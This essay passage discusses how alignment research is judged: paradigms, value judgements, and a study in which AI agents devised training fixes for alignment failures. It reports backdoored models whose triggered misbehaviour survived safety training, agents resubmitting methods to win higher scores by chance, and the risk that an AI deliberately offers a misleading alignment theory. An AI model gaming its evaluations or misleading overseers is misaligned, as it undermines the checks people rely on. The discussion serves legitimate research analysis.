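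The standard works only if the schools share some acute problems. It can also reward an impressive but irrelevant success. Logical induction impressed people outside MIRI, but Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the agenda it belonged to. The standard also does little to answer the streetlight objection, since problems that everyone recognises and somebody can solve soon may be exactly the ones that attract researchers because they are easy to work on. Kwa could reply that outsiders have no reason to join an agenda that never solves a problem for anyone.

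In an unreviewed manuscript, *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that some strands of empirical alignment research are already unified enough for philosophers to study as a science. Researchers in these strands share techniques, make general claims about how the techniques behave, and build on one another's work. The most familiar technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to score well by those predictions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared, and showed that this form of reinforcement learning and two other standard techniques sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Anyone in the area can understand that result and try to improve on it.

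Kuhn's account allows for such progress within a single school. Someone who trains models with human feedback and someone who proves theorems about agents can each work to clear standards but have no shared way to decide whose work matters more. Dung leaves open whether alignment research as a whole has a single subject matter. So the term "pre-paradigmatic" still suits the field, but that is a poor reason for a research group to have no standards of its own.

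### How values enter the choice

Few people dispute that values influence which topics scientists study. Dung's main claim is that in alignment research, more than in most sciences, values also influence how researchers design studies and what they conclude from them.

The central claims of AI safety research mix facts with value judgements. To say that a training method made a model more helpful and less harmful, a researcher must decide what counts as help and harm. Dung imagines someone who thinks users often underrate the helpfulness of long, nuanced answers because these take effort to read. By her standard, training on users' ratings works less well than the published results suggest, although she accepts all the data.

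Dung's second reason is that mistakes are likely and could do a lot of damage. Every researcher has to decide how much evidence to require. Requiring more evidence of a danger means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and the right balance depends on which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a catastrophe should require more evidence that a safety method works than someone who mainly fears delaying a useful product.

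Researchers could make their claims conditional, for example by saying that a method makes a model harmless *if* harm means what a certain group of raters said it means, but Dung says they seldom do. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he discusses describes any of the study's assumptions as ethical. He chose those studies as prominent examples, and he acknowledges that only a full review of the literature could show how common the omission is. Because such claims depend on ethical assumptions, two people can read the same paper and reasonably disagree about whether its agenda is succeeding, even if its results are correct. Better experiments alone therefore won't settle every dispute about where to work. Dung would like researchers to state their values openly, invite criticism from the public, and give more power to people without strong commercial interests.

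### What automated researchers can be asked to do

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research, and the problems people can give them are mostly ones where results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattering a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

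For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods, and tried these out on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They shared their results on a forum. An evaluator scored each trained model on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

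share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one test. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of about 35% but a geometric mean of only about 22%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept another test hidden, and forbade the agents to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

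The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Its advantage held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

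Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

The study also offers some evidence on Nesov's hope that human agendas could guide AI researchers. Thirty runs that began from a human idea scored similarly to thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But the human ideas were short proposals for well-defined tasks, and every run could draw on the human literature, so the comparison doesn't show whether years of work on a deeper theory would help.

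The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than their number might suggest. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, and for power-seeking, 95% came from one other family of techniques. These choices largely followed the dominant literature. The narrow range did not lower the scores, but it could lead to worse results on a problem where the usual approach is wrong. When the researchers required two more agents to propose only novel methods, the results in the simulated conversations were much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

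Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that tried harder to win could manipulate the tests. They also note that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and that the tests are only stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use. The agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed yet, because there is no test for it.

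An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers. Labour this cheap makes scored problems much more attractive to funders and companies, even if the problems are no more important than before. The next few yearly counts may show whether people have begun to change agendas for this reason.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) why some parts of the field would be harder to automate than others. Some research is meant to improve a numerical score, and much of the rest is ordinary experimental science, whose results other people can repeat. Conceptual research deals with questions such as which goals a future system would form, or whether a safety argument that works for present models will still work for more capable ones. Nobody can yet settle these questions by experiment, and there is seldom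 a formal proof to check, so people have to judge the arguments. Experts who have studied them for years still disagree.

An AI system could therefore produce a persuasive but mistaken theory of alignment without anyone noticing the error. It might do so through incompetence or, if it were misaligned, deliberately. Carlsmith still hopes that people can automate this work by first automating experimental research and using it to learn how to oversee AI systems and judge when to trust their reasoning. That order makes sense for safety, but conceptual agendas would be the last to benefit from AI labour.

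Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. For an agenda such as agent foundations, building the test is most of the unsolved problem. If automation frees researchers from routine experiments, some could spend the time building tests, but they would have to choose this over work that AI could help them finish within a week.
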